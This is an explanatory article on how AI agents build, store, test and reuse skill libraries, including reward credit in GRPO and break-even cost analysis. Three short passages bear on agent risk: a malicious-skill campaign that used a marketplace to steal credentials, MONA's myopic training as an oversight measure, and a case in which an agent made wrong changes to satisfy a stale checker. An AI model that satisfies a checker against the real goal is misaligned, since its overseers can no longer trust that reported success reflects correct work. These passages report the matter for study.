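# Reusable tools and skill libraries in AI agents: how investment beyond the current task is made, measured and rewarded

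## What is a skill library, and why does its payoff come later?

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures that an AI agent keeps from one task to the next. The procedures may be short programs, written instructions, or folders containing both. People write some of these libraries, while agents write others, using time and computation during one task in the hope of saving more on later tasks.

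Suppose a company gives an agent a sales file in which some dates read 03/04/26 and others 3 April 2026, several customers appear twice, and the prices are stored as text. The agent can correct the file by hand, or it can write a function, a named piece of code that takes any table, along with the names of its date and price columns, and returns a clean one. For this one file, working by hand may well be quicker, because a general function has to handle columns in another order and date formats that this file doesn't contain, and the agent has to test it. But if ten more branches send in files with the same faults, an agent that kept the function can run it on each file instead of starting again.

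*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), a test of when agents choose to build tools, treats this choice as an investment of a fixed amount of effort now for possible reuse later. Wang and Xu argue that a user should prefer an agent that makes a few tools with many uses over one that makes many single-use tools. But the agent usually does not know which tasks are coming. If it builds tools too eagerly, it wastes effort on problems that never recur, and if it waits too long, it misses chances to use them. How many files the function must handle to break even depends on how much effort it took to write and how much it saves each time.

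### What an agent is, and what it loses between tasks

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the result comes back as text that the model reads before writing the next command. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, a survey of tool use by language models, borrow an older textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. By that definition, a model that opens a sales file and saves a corrected copy is an agent, but one that only calls a calculator arguably is not.

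A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During the spreadsheet task, the window holds the user's request, the descriptions of the available commands, and every command so far with its result. The next task usually starts with a fresh window that doesn't include the work from the last one. The model itself hasn't changed either, because its weights (the numbers that make it up) stay fixed unless someone trains it further. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of error a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

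A library avoids this because it is stored outside the model, typically as files on a disk. It lasts beyond the context window in which the agent wrote it.

### Supplied, one-off and stored tools

In the tool survey's definition, a tool is a function that runs outside the model and that the model uses by writing a call to it. For instance, to find out the weather, the model writes the name of a weather function. A server runs the function and sends back "sunny", and the model continues its sentence.

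An agent's developers supply many of its tools before the task begins, such as a search engine or a file editor, and the agent only has to call them. An agent that can write code can also make its own tools. For the sales file, it might write ten lines that fix column C of that one file, run them once and not keep them. A one-off tool like this has to save more work within the current task than it takes to make. Very often it does, since writing ten lines of code takes less work than making two thousand corrections by hand.

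A stored tool may contain almost the same ten lines. But the agent has replaced "column C" with a column name that the caller supplies, tested the function on dates that weren't in the first file, added a description and saved the tool where an agent can find it for later tasks. The first file didn't need this extra work, which helps only if the tool is reused on later files.

The spreadsheet agent has to judge whether more files like the current one are coming, but some research systems have not had to make that kind of judgment. The tool survey describes CREATOR, a 2023 system that solved more problems by letting a model write tools, but the model wrote new ones for individual problems. LATM, from the same year, built reusable Python tools, but for sets of problems that all needed the same tool.

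### Code, written instructions, and folders that hold both

"Skill" is the wider word. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, and a library as a collection of skills with some means of finding or combining them. Li's survey covers 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and finds the word in six different senses:

- executable code
- lessons written in ordinary language
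- packages built around a file named SKILL.md
- adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for use with a particular model
- records of past attempts
- labels for what an agent can do

Li treats records and labels as borderline cases. Adapters pose a different problem because nobody can read one to see what it does. The only way to check one is to watch how the model behaves with it.

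Jiang and colleagues define a skill more strictly, requiring a condition for when it applies, a procedure to follow, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent or other software can call it. This excludes plans, which the agent makes for one occasion, and memories of past events, which don't include how to act. The cleaning function would qualify only once a note stored with it, or the software around the agent, determines which files it suits. Many systems are less strict about this, but the requirement is sensible because a stored function is of little use to an agent that cannot tell when to use it.

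The difference between code and instructions matters most for how much computation a skill uses. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* points out that sorting a list by generating it token by token takes far more computation than running a sorting program, and that code gives the same result each time. The article's example is a skill for PDF forms, which includes a script that extracts the form's fields. Claude, Anthropic's model, can run that script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window. But the model has to read instructions into the window every time it uses them, and it may interpret them slightly differently from one use to the next.

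Instructions can convey judgement. Writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Jones says in *Agent Skills* that an agent may know how to do a job in general but not know a team's own process or what the team counts as a good result. In the spreadsheet case, a rule for standardizing dates belongs in code, but a paragraph of English is better for explaining that two customers with the same name and different addresses may be one person who has moved, and that the agent should ask before merging them.

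Mixed skills hold both, and the best-known format for them is Agent Skills, which came from Anthropic. Each skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which gives a name, a description and the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads skills in stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of each skill. If a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions, then runs the scripts or opens the other documents as needed. Loading in stages lets an agent keep many skills available while using little of its context window, but even a skill that is never used takes up a line or two of that window in every task.

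Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, published the format as an open standard that December and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that by then more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, and people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. These figures don't show how often an installed skill saved work, or how many of the million skills agents wrote. In its earlier article, Anthropic advised users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as they worked together, and hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

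### How reinforcement learning scores an attempt

Whether an agent writes reusable functions without being asked depends in part on how its developers trained it, and much of that training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward behaviour more likely.

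A task is one problem with its own success check. For the sales file, the check might be a program that compares the agent's output with a correct version and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward. An episode often contains exactly one task, but it can contain more. For example, a developer could treat the first sales file and the ten after it as a single episode with eleven checks.

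Several of the training methods that bear on skill libraries build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward means little until there is something to compare it with, since a success on an easy problem deserves less notice than one on a hard problem. An older method, PPO, gets its comparison from a second model, typically about as large as the first, which learns to predict the reward. GRPO does without the second model. It has the agent attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the average of the group:

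$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five attempts at a mathematics problem, three right and two wrong. The mean is 0.6, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.4 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. In the basic version, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the agent wrote a function halfway through, training makes that function more or less likely based on the result of the whole attempt, regardless of what the function contributed.

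The original formula then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the advantages become roughly 0.82 and −1.22. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division because, as the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, rewards hardly differ on very easy or very hard problems, and dividing by a tiny number can make training unstable.

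With or without the division, GRPO learns only from differences in reward within the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works through the case of right-or-wrong rewards. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Cost in one task, benefit in another

Skill libraries are hard to reward because the work of building them happens in one task and the benefit comes in later ones. On the first sales file, an attempt that writes the general function and an attempt that corrects the rows by hand both end with a clean file, and both score 1. If the developer also penalises time or tokens, the attempt that wrote the function may well score lower. The function's advantage shows only on the next ten files, and per-task scoring credits behaviour during a task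 only for that task's result. If the episode covers all eleven files and the reward reflects the work saved, writing the function can be the best move the agent makes. Whether training rewards that extra work therefore depends on where scoring stops. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning has typically considered the reward for one example at a time, while it often takes several tasks to find out whether a skill is any good. An agent trained on single tasks may still write reusable code, because it has read a lot of code by human programmers who did, or because a function also helps within one large file, but the scoring gives it no reason to do so for the sake of the next file.

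Some safety researchers see a reason to stop counting an agent's rewards early. An objective that ignores everything after a set boundary is called myopic. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose setting the boundary after one step or a few, because agents trained on long-run reward can learn multi-step plans that score well but that people do not understand well enough to judge. They say that such training removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour, and that it may reduce performance because the agent also fails to learn some very good strategies. If the boundary came at the end of each task, the agent could also lose the incentive to write a function for the next ten spreadsheets.

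## How do agents write, store and reuse tools?

An agent that keeps a library notices a need that is likely to recur, writes a procedure for it, tests the procedure and stores it with a description. On a later task, the agent finds the procedure and runs it, sometimes after adapting it. Sometimes the agent or a person has to repair or delete a stored procedure. A mistake at any step can cancel the benefit of reuse. An untested function for cleaning sales files may corrupt the next file. If the function's description is vague, the agent may never find it and may go back to correcting dates by hand.

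### Voyager, an early agent with its own library

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials to make tools and buildings. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, controlled the character by writing short programs. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, so the agent kept what it learned mainly by saving programs.

Minecraft has no set goal, so GPT-4 proposed tasks for the agent, a process Wang and colleagues call an automatic curriculum. The prompt included instructions to choose tasks that would lead to varied discoveries without being too hard for the agent at that stage. It also listed what the character was carrying, what was nearby, and which tasks had succeeded or failed. GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, such as asking for a copper sword, which the game didn't have at the time.

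GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task, with instructions in its prompt to make each function generic and reusable because later functions would build on it. So Voyager's designers had decided in advance that generalizing was worth the extra work.

The software ran each program and returned any error messages along with reports from the game, for example that the character needed seven more iron ingots to make a chestplate. GPT-4 used these to revise its code. A second instance of GPT-4 judged from the character's state whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. Only programs that passed this check entered the library. If the agent had not completed the task after four rounds, it moved on to another.

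GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, wrote a description of each stored program. Another model converted the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafted a rough plan, and the software fetched the five programs whose descriptions best matched the plan and the latest feedback from the game. GPT-4 could then write new programs that called those five.

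Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without the library to find out what it contributed. In one test, the agent started with nothing and had 160 rounds of prompting to make tools from increasingly better materials. It reached iron tools after an average of 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. The library made little difference for wooden and stone tools. One run in three reached diamond tools with the library, and none did without it.

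In another test, the agent entered a new world with an empty inventory and had to make four items it had not been asked to make before. The table gives the average number of rounds, with successful runs in brackets.

| Item | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
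| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The library saved between 6 and 17 rounds per item. But the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without it, so on these tasks the library mainly saved effort. The sample is small, with three runs per item, and the counts leave out the rounds used to build the library. The self-check seems to have mattered a great deal, since the agent discovered 73% fewer different items in open-ended play when Wang and colleagues removed it.

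### A strong model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

Voyager used its most expensive model to write every program. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between two models, reasoning that writing a general function is harder than calling one. In their system, LATM, GPT-4 reads three solved examples of one kind of problem and writes a Python function to solve them. It then writes test calls for three more examples, and the software runs them. If the function passes, LATM stores it with the test calls, which show how to turn a question in English into a call. GPT-3.5 reads both and answers each new question by writing one call.

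For puzzles that give clues about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and keeps the one that fits, so GPT-3.5 only has to translate the clues into the function's format. Cai and colleagues tested six kinds of problem, with 240 questions for each, and measured the percentage of right answers.

| Kind of problem | GPT-3.5 without a tool | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 without a tool |
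|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

With the tool, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on four of the six tasks. A GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call at the time. If a GPT-4 call costs $C$ and a GPT-3.5 call costs $c$, answering $n$ questions costs about $nC$ with GPT-4 and about $nc + C$ with LATM. The added $C$ is the cost of making the tool, which happens only once but in practice takes several calls. These accuracies and prices date from 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the saving has the same form whenever one model is much cheaper than another.

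Cai and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 some of GPT-4's written reasoning in place of a function, and it scored only 36.8% on the ordering puzzles.

Outside an experiment, different kinds of questions arrive mixed together, so LATM has a third model, the dispatcher, which compares each question with the stored tools. If a tool fits, the question goes to the cheap model. Otherwise, a strong model or a person answers it, and LATM keeps the question until it has collected enough similar ones to make a tool. Waiting avoids making tools for needs that never recur, but the first few questions of each kind cost more to answer.

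GPT-3.5, acting as the dispatcher, picked the right tool 95% of the time. In a separate test that included unfamiliar kinds of problem, it correctly judged whether LATM needed a new tool 96% of the time. But these choices were easy because the tasks, such as sorting words and scheduling a meeting, were so different. A dispatcher for office work would have to distinguish between much more similar requests.

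### Writing after, before or during the task

Recognizing a recurring need is harder when nobody has sorted the problems by type. Jiang and colleagues call it an open question how an agent can find the boundaries of a skill without task definitions from people or a clear signal of success. Later systems deal with this partly by choosing when to write a skill.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a method in which an agent that uses websites writes functions after it finishes a task. The agent's basic actions are single clicks and keystrokes. When a model judges that a task has succeeded, ASI removes the failed steps from the record and asks the model to turn parts of the remaining steps into functions. In one case, the agent had clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews" and then searched the reviews for the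 word "satisfied". ASI produced one function that opens the reviews page and another that searches it for any term.

An agent that writes a tool afterwards has already seen the procedure work, but only once, so it has little evidence about which details will change next time. The search function takes any term, while the other function depends on two links that may exist only on that site.

In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the agent also turns successful attempts into functions, but it makes these attempts as practice, before any user's task arrives. It spends 160 rounds on a website, setting itself short exercises or testing functions it has already written. On a medical site, for example, it practised identifying a pill from its colour, shape and imprint.

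Zheng and colleagues tested the resulting libraries on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o mini, using functions that GPT-4o had written, rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. These rates don't account for the resources used in practice, which the agent bases on a guess about what users will want.

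*DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) has the agent write Python code at every step, either calling functions it already has or defining new ones, and the computer runs the code immediately. New functions go into the library. Keeping a function takes very little extra work because the agent had to write it for the current task anyway, but for the same reason the function may suit only that task.

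Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on GAIA, a set of varied questions that call for web searches, reading files and calculation. It answered 41.8% correctly with functions stored from 200 earlier tasks, and 38.8% when it could write functions but had none stored. Removing the tools that people had supplied at the start lowered the score much more, to 23.0%. The three-point gain is weak evidence that the library helped, because the budget didn't allow enough repeated runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. A higher score alone also doesn't prove that the agent reused the stored functions.

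### Testing before storing

LATM's tests caught many functions that were too narrow. When Cai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make the tools, it failed all five attempts at three of the six kinds of problem, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts on the same three. The tests were much less useful for repair, as GPT-4 used the error messages to correct a mistake only twice in 60 trials.

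ASI tests a new function by repeating the task it came from. It rewrites the record so that the new functions replace the clicks they cover, then deletes any basic actions after the last function call. In the example with the reviews, the original record ended with the agent sending the user the right answer, "2". If ASI had left that step in, the test would have succeeded even if the functions did nothing. With that step deleted, the agent has to finish the task from wherever the functions leave it. ASI stores the functions the agent called if a model judges the task solved, the agent called at least one new function, and every function call changed the web page.

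Only 15.6% of ASI's attempts to add functions passed testing. On WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.7% of tasks without skills, 36.3% with an earlier method that stores written instructions, and 40.4% with ASI. Wang and colleagues then used the shopping site to separate the effect of testing skills from that of using code. The agent solved 32.6% of tasks there with untested written instructions, 39.0% with skills tested as programs but given to it as written instructions, and 40.1% when it could run the programs directly. Most of the gain on that site therefore seems to have come from keeping bad skills out of the library.

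Repeating the original task still can't show that a function will work on a different one. For the sales file, a better test would use a file from another branch, with the columns in a different order. The judging model may also be wrong. Voyager's checker sometimes failed to recognize spider string in the character's inventory as proof that it had beaten a spider. An error like that keeps a good program out of the library. The opposite error is more serious because it adds a bad program that later programs may call.

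### Storing skills so that the agent can find them

An agent with five or ten tools can read all their descriptions at the start of a task. Wang and colleagues explain in their tool survey that hundreds of descriptions won't fit in the model's context window, so the system needs a search step to pick out a few.

Voyager searches its library for every task. DynaSaur instead gives the agent a search function that returns the ten closest matches, and the agent chooses when to call it. This keeps unneeded functions out of the context window, but an agent may not search if it doesn't suspect that a useful function exists. SkillWeaver uses a model to select functions and leaves out any that cannot run from the current page. Even then, when GPT-4o was asked to save a hamburger recipe, it missed a function that searched for recipes by cuisine. Li reports that searching a library as one undivided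 list can work less well as the library grows.

The description matters more in Agent Skills, the format built around SKILL.md, because the agent reads only a skill's name and description before deciding whether to open it. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* shows a folder for a company's brand rules, containing SKILL.md, separate guides to documents and slides, and a script that applies a template. Because these are ordinary files, a team can share them through Google Drive or track changes with Git. Anthropic reports that not only engineers but also product managers and analysts write skills.

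OpenAI, a competitor, uses the same format. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these products, noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, by 20 December 2025. The code editors Cursor and VS Code had already adopted the format. An experimental field in SKILL.md lets the writer list the commands that a skill may use, though not every product supports it. The format specifies how to package and load a skill, but it doesn't require a test like ASI's before a skill enters the library, so whoever writes the skill or builds the product decides whether to test it.

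OpenClaw, an open agent framework, goes further in encouraging agents to write their own skills. It supplies four basic tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands, and agents are meant to add further abilities by writing code. People can also publish skills on its registry, ClawHub, which grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks. Sharing on this scale exposes agents to malicious skills, a danger that a private library mostly avoids. An agent's search can return a skill that has a convincing description but does harm when it runs. In the ClawHavoc campaign, described by Jiang and colleagues, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in an agent marketplace to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

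### Running, repairing and deleting

A stored function that fits the task can save many steps. The agent with ASI took 4 steps to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses. It took 27 with written instructions, and without skills it ran out of steps at 50.

The agent also has to give the tool the right inputs. In LATM's bracket problems, GPT-4 sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the text to the function, which then returned a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 did this less often and scored higher with the same tool. When SkillWeaver's agent was looking for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it chose a suitable search function but typed "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing.

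A function can also stop working when its environment changes. When Wang and colleagues moved ASI's skills from a simulated shop to the website of Target, an American retailer, the product search function still worked, but the sorting function failed because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target's site opens a sidebar. The agent usually noticed such mismatches and didn't use the function. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web skills last longer if they record what the agent is trying to do, such as filling in the departure field, rather than the identifier of a particular box. Written instructions have this advantage because they let the agent look for the box itself. On ten tasks moved to Google Maps, the success rate was 100% with written instructions and 93.3% with ASI's programs, although the programs took fewer steps.

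Tools are easier to repair if the library keeps a history of their use. SkillWeaver stores this history as a log inside each function's description. The log for the pill finder records that clicking "Search" failed because several buttons matched, and that a later version identified the button more precisely. An agent that reads the log can avoid repeating the mistake.

Li lists adding, refining, merging, splitting and pruning skills among the ways to change a library, but finds that people still write the skills in many libraries once and rarely update them. Old skills that nobody deletes turn up in searches alongside better ones, and an agent may pick one that no longer works. Jiang and colleagues call this build-up of old skills "skill debt", after the technical debt that programmers accumulate by putting off repairs.

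Maintaining a tool is also an investment. If a new column in a file breaks an agent's cleaning function, the agent can often finish faster by correcting that file by hand, but the function will still be broken for the next task.

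## How many reuses does a tool need to pay for itself?

A tool pays for itself once the work it has saved equals the work of making it. Let $C$ be the cost of building the tool, $c_0$ the cost of one task without it, and $c_1$ the cost of one task with it. Doing $n$ tasks costs $nc_0$ without the tool and $C + nc_1$ with it. The two totals are equal when $n$ reaches the break-even count:

$$n^* = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_1}$$

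If $n^*$ is not a whole number, it has to be rounded up. If $c_1$ is not below $c_0$, the tool never breaks even, because using it saves nothing.

Suppose correcting one of the sales files by hand takes 20,000 tokens. Writing and testing the general function takes 30,000, and running it on a file and checking the result takes 5,000. Each use saves 15,000 tokens, so the function breaks even after two uses.

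| Files | Tokens by hand | Tokens with the function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 80,000 |

The break-even count depends heavily on the gap between $c_0$ and $c_1$. If each use took 15,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the same function would need six uses, and at 19,000 it would need thirty. When a tool saves only a little per use, a small error in measuring $c_0$ or $c_1$ can change the count a great deal.

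The formula can count tokens, money or time, and a tool may break even in one of these but not in another. It also gives a token saved on the tenth file the same weight as one saved on the second, while a training objective may weight them differently.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Some attempts to build a tool fail, as most of ASI's did. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent keeps trying until one works, the expected cost of a working tool is $C/p$. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that revises its own tools while working. They include failed attempts and testing in the cost of the task that prompted them, because a fast tool may have been expensive to produce and reporting only its running cost would hide that.

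An agent that uses a tool also has to find it and read what it returns. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with CodeGraph, a program that looks up functions and the connections between them. With CodeGraph, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cut its rereading of code by more than 75%, but its cost per task rose by 8% on one set of tasks and 12% on another. Only the second rise was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Each CodeGraph query returned at least eight times as much text as an ordinary lookup. The agent also stopped handing its exploration to a cheaper model, so the main model did that reading at three times the price per token.

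Reusing a tool where it no longer fits can do more harm than wasting a call. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs that check whether a web agent has finished its task. One program was hard-coded to check for a particular team at a company, named "Backend". After the name passed to a different team, the program rejected a correct result. The agent, told only that its work had not been accepted, then moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted the mistake.

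Suppose that searching for the tool adds $r$ per use and upkeep adds $m$. A share $w$ of uses goes wrong, and each of these costs an extra $e$ to put right. The break-even count becomes:

$$n^* = \frac{C/p}{c_0 - c_1 - r - m - we}$$

Suppose half of all attempts to build the cleaning function fail. Searching and upkeep each take 500 tokens per use, and one use in ten goes wrong, so the agent has to spend 20,000 tokens redoing the file by hand. Building the function now takes an expected 60,000 tokens, twice as many as before, and the saving per use drops from 15,000 to 12,000. The function therefore needs five uses instead of two to recover the tokens spent building it. Five is still a slight underestimate, since the agent may also search the library on tasks for which it holds nothing useful.

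A tool can also change the quality of the work. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent stored a procedure for controlling a simulated heating system, and its success rate on that task fell from 80% to 20%. The procedure relied on a calibration that had suited one run but wasn't reliable in others. If the agent could retry until it succeeded, it would need five attempts on average with the skill and 1.25 without it, so the skill would lower the total cost only if it cut the cost of each attempt by more than three quarters. When a tool affects accuracy, it is fairer to compare the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

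### When nobody knows how many tasks are coming

An agent can apply the formula directly if it knows it will receive ten files, but more often it has one file and doesn't know whether it will receive another.

Computer scientists study this kind of choice as the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis each day or buy a pair, but doesn't know how many days the season will last. A simple rule is to rent until the total rent equals the price of the skis, and then buy.

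For the agent, correcting a file by hand is like renting, and building the function is like buying. Each file takes at least 5,000 tokens either way, so the rent is only the extra 15,000 that manual work takes. Building the function takes 30,000 tokens. Under the rule, the agent corrects two files by hand and builds the function if a third arrives.

The rule uses at most twice as many avoidable tokens, meaning those beyond the 5,000 per file, as an agent that knew $n$ in advance. The extra tokens needed to do one task by hand are $d = c_0 - c_1$. An agent that knew $n$ would choose the option that used fewer tokens, so it would use $\min(nd, C)$ avoidable tokens. If the tasks stop before an agent following the rule builds the tool, it has used $nd$, which is no more than $C$ and is therefore the minimum possible. If the tasks continue, it has used $C$ on extra manual work and another $C$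 to build the tool, for a total of $2C$, while the agent that knew $n$ would have used $C$.

The worst case here is a season of exactly three files. The agent uses 40,000 tokens on the first two, then 35,000 to build the function and use it once. The total is 75,000 tokens, compared with 45,000 if it had built the function at the start. With ten files, waiting brings the total to 110,000 instead of 80,000. The difference stays at 30,000 tokens however many more files arrive, so it becomes a smaller share of the total.

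Karlin, Manasse, Rudolph and Sleator proved a guarantee of this kind in *Competitive Snoopy Caching* (1988). They studied computers in which several processors hold copies of the same data. A processor can keep doing a little work to update its copy, or drop the copy and risk doing more work to fetch the data again.

When a tool needs only a few uses to pay for itself, the agent can do somewhat better by building it one task earlier. If it builds the function when the second sales file arrives, its avoidable cost is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible. This version of the rule gives a ratio of $2 - d/C$ when $C/d$ is a whole number, which approaches 2 as the break-even count grows. No fixed rule has a better guarantee, because the tasks may stop just after the agent builds. Karlin, Manasse, McGeoch and Owicki showed in 1990 that choosing the moment to build at random, with suitable probabilities,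 lowers the expected ratio to about 1.58.

These guarantees assume that the agent knows how much work the tool will take to build and how much it will save, but knows nothing about future demand. Real agents often know something about future demand but can't estimate the work accurately. If a user mentions that ten more branches will send files, the agent should build the tool at once, but it may badly underestimate how long a general function takes to write. The ski-rental problem also ignores a benefit of waiting. An agent that has corrected two files by hand has seen how they differ and may write a better function for the third. LATM's dispatcher gets some of this benefit by collecting several similar questions before requesting a tool.

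### Measured counts

Reported break-even points range from a single use to never, but the studies measured different things. In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents write a skill for a task and then solve the same task again in a fresh workspace. Lin and colleagues did much the same on other tasks. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had one agent repair and document the code behind 36 machine-learning papers so that other agents could rerun the experiments. Ning and colleagues compared stored checking programs with paying a model for a new judgement each time. Hu and colleagues turned the records of 300 past programming tasks into written rules and tried them on 300 different tasks.

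| Study | Compared with | Cost counted | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | No skill | Tokens or fees | Never |
| Peng and colleagues | No skill | Elapsed time | 14 or 9 reuses |
| Lin and colleagues | Skills written by people | Elapsed time | 1 reuse |
| Lin and colleagues | Skills written by people | Tokens | About 3 reuses |
| Lin and colleagues | No skill | Tokens | About 5 reuses |
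| Ning and colleagues | A new judgement by a model | Fees | Medians of 12 and 10 assessments |
| Wang and colleagues | The papers' original code | Fees | 8, 13 or 9 rounds of all 36 papers |
| Hu and colleagues | No added rules | Fees | About 60, 260 and 280 tasks in the three settings with clear savings |

The count of five and the counts in the last row come from dividing the published building costs by the published savings.

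In EvoClawBench, skills never recovered their cost in fees, because runs with a skill were no cheaper than runs without one ($c_1$ was not below $c_0$). On 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, direct work cost $1.26, while writing skills beforehand and using them once cost $3.75. Attempting the tasks, writing the skills afterwards and then attempting the tasks again cost $4.13. Runs with a skill were faster, so elapsed time broke even after 14 reuses for skills written beforehand and 9 for those written afterwards. Scores fell slightly in both cases.

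These results are only weak evidence about skills in general. Peng and colleagues ran each task once per condition. In one of their checks, on four tasks, an empty skill raised the agent's score by about 20 points and cut token use by a third compared with working without skills. A real skill raised the score by only 4 points. An empty skill can't have taught the agent anything, so some of the apparent effects of skills must come from chance or from the different prompt.

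### Why the counts differ

The choice of comparison accounts for part of the spread. In MUSE-Autoskill, creating a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens, and a run with it took 499,000. The same tasks took 638,000 tokens with skills written by people, which gives the published figure of roughly three reuses. With no skill, they took 579,000, so an agent without human-written skills needs about five reuses. The comparison with human skills also leaves out the work people did to write them.

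Lin and colleagues ran two other agents on the same benchmark with the same underlying model, GPT-5.5. Claude Code's skills broke even after about four reuses, compared with using no skill. OpenAI's Codex used 922,000 tokens per run with its own skills and 325,000 without them, so its skills would never break even on tokens, although they more than halved the time. Each agent's figures cover only the tasks for which it managed to write a skill, so the three sets of tasks differ a little. Still, because the agents shared a model, much of the difference seems to come from the software around the model and the skills each agent produced.

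The checking programs in AgentProofBench replace an unusually expensive alternative, which is asking a model for a new judgement each time. A finished program runs without a model, so each use costs nothing in model fees and takes about 0.6 seconds, against 21 seconds for a new judgement. Building a program cost a median of 1.7 cents with the cheaper of two DeepSeek models and 7.7 cents with the other. The median break-even points were twelve and ten assessments respectively, with ranges of 2 to 29 and 2 to 36. When the data behind a task had changed, the programs accepted about 90% of valid results, while new judgements accepted 97% to 100%. The break-even counts don't include the unnecessary work an agent may do after a program rejects a valid result.

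The number of reuses needed to break even depends on model prices during both building and reuse, as ReproBridge shows most clearly. Claude Opus 5, an expensive model, built all 36 packages for $5,026 in fees, or about $140 per paper. Each round of reuse, in which an agent reproduced all 36 papers again, saved $653 with Sonnet 4.6, $409 with Sonnet 5 and $615 with Opus 5 itself. Recovering the building fees would therefore take 8, 13 and 9 rounds, respectively. A team that wants to reproduce each paper only once or twice would not recover them. The calculation also leaves out the costs of computing hardware, auditing and maintenance.

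Wang and colleagues give no break-even count for the fourth model they tested, Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running it cost $392 per round on the original code and $326 on the repaired packages. At a saving of $66 per round, it would take 77 rounds to recover what was spent on Opus 5. In ReproBridge, an expensive model saved work for a model that was already cheap to run. LATM had a more favourable arrangement, in which a cheap model with a tool replaced an expensive one.

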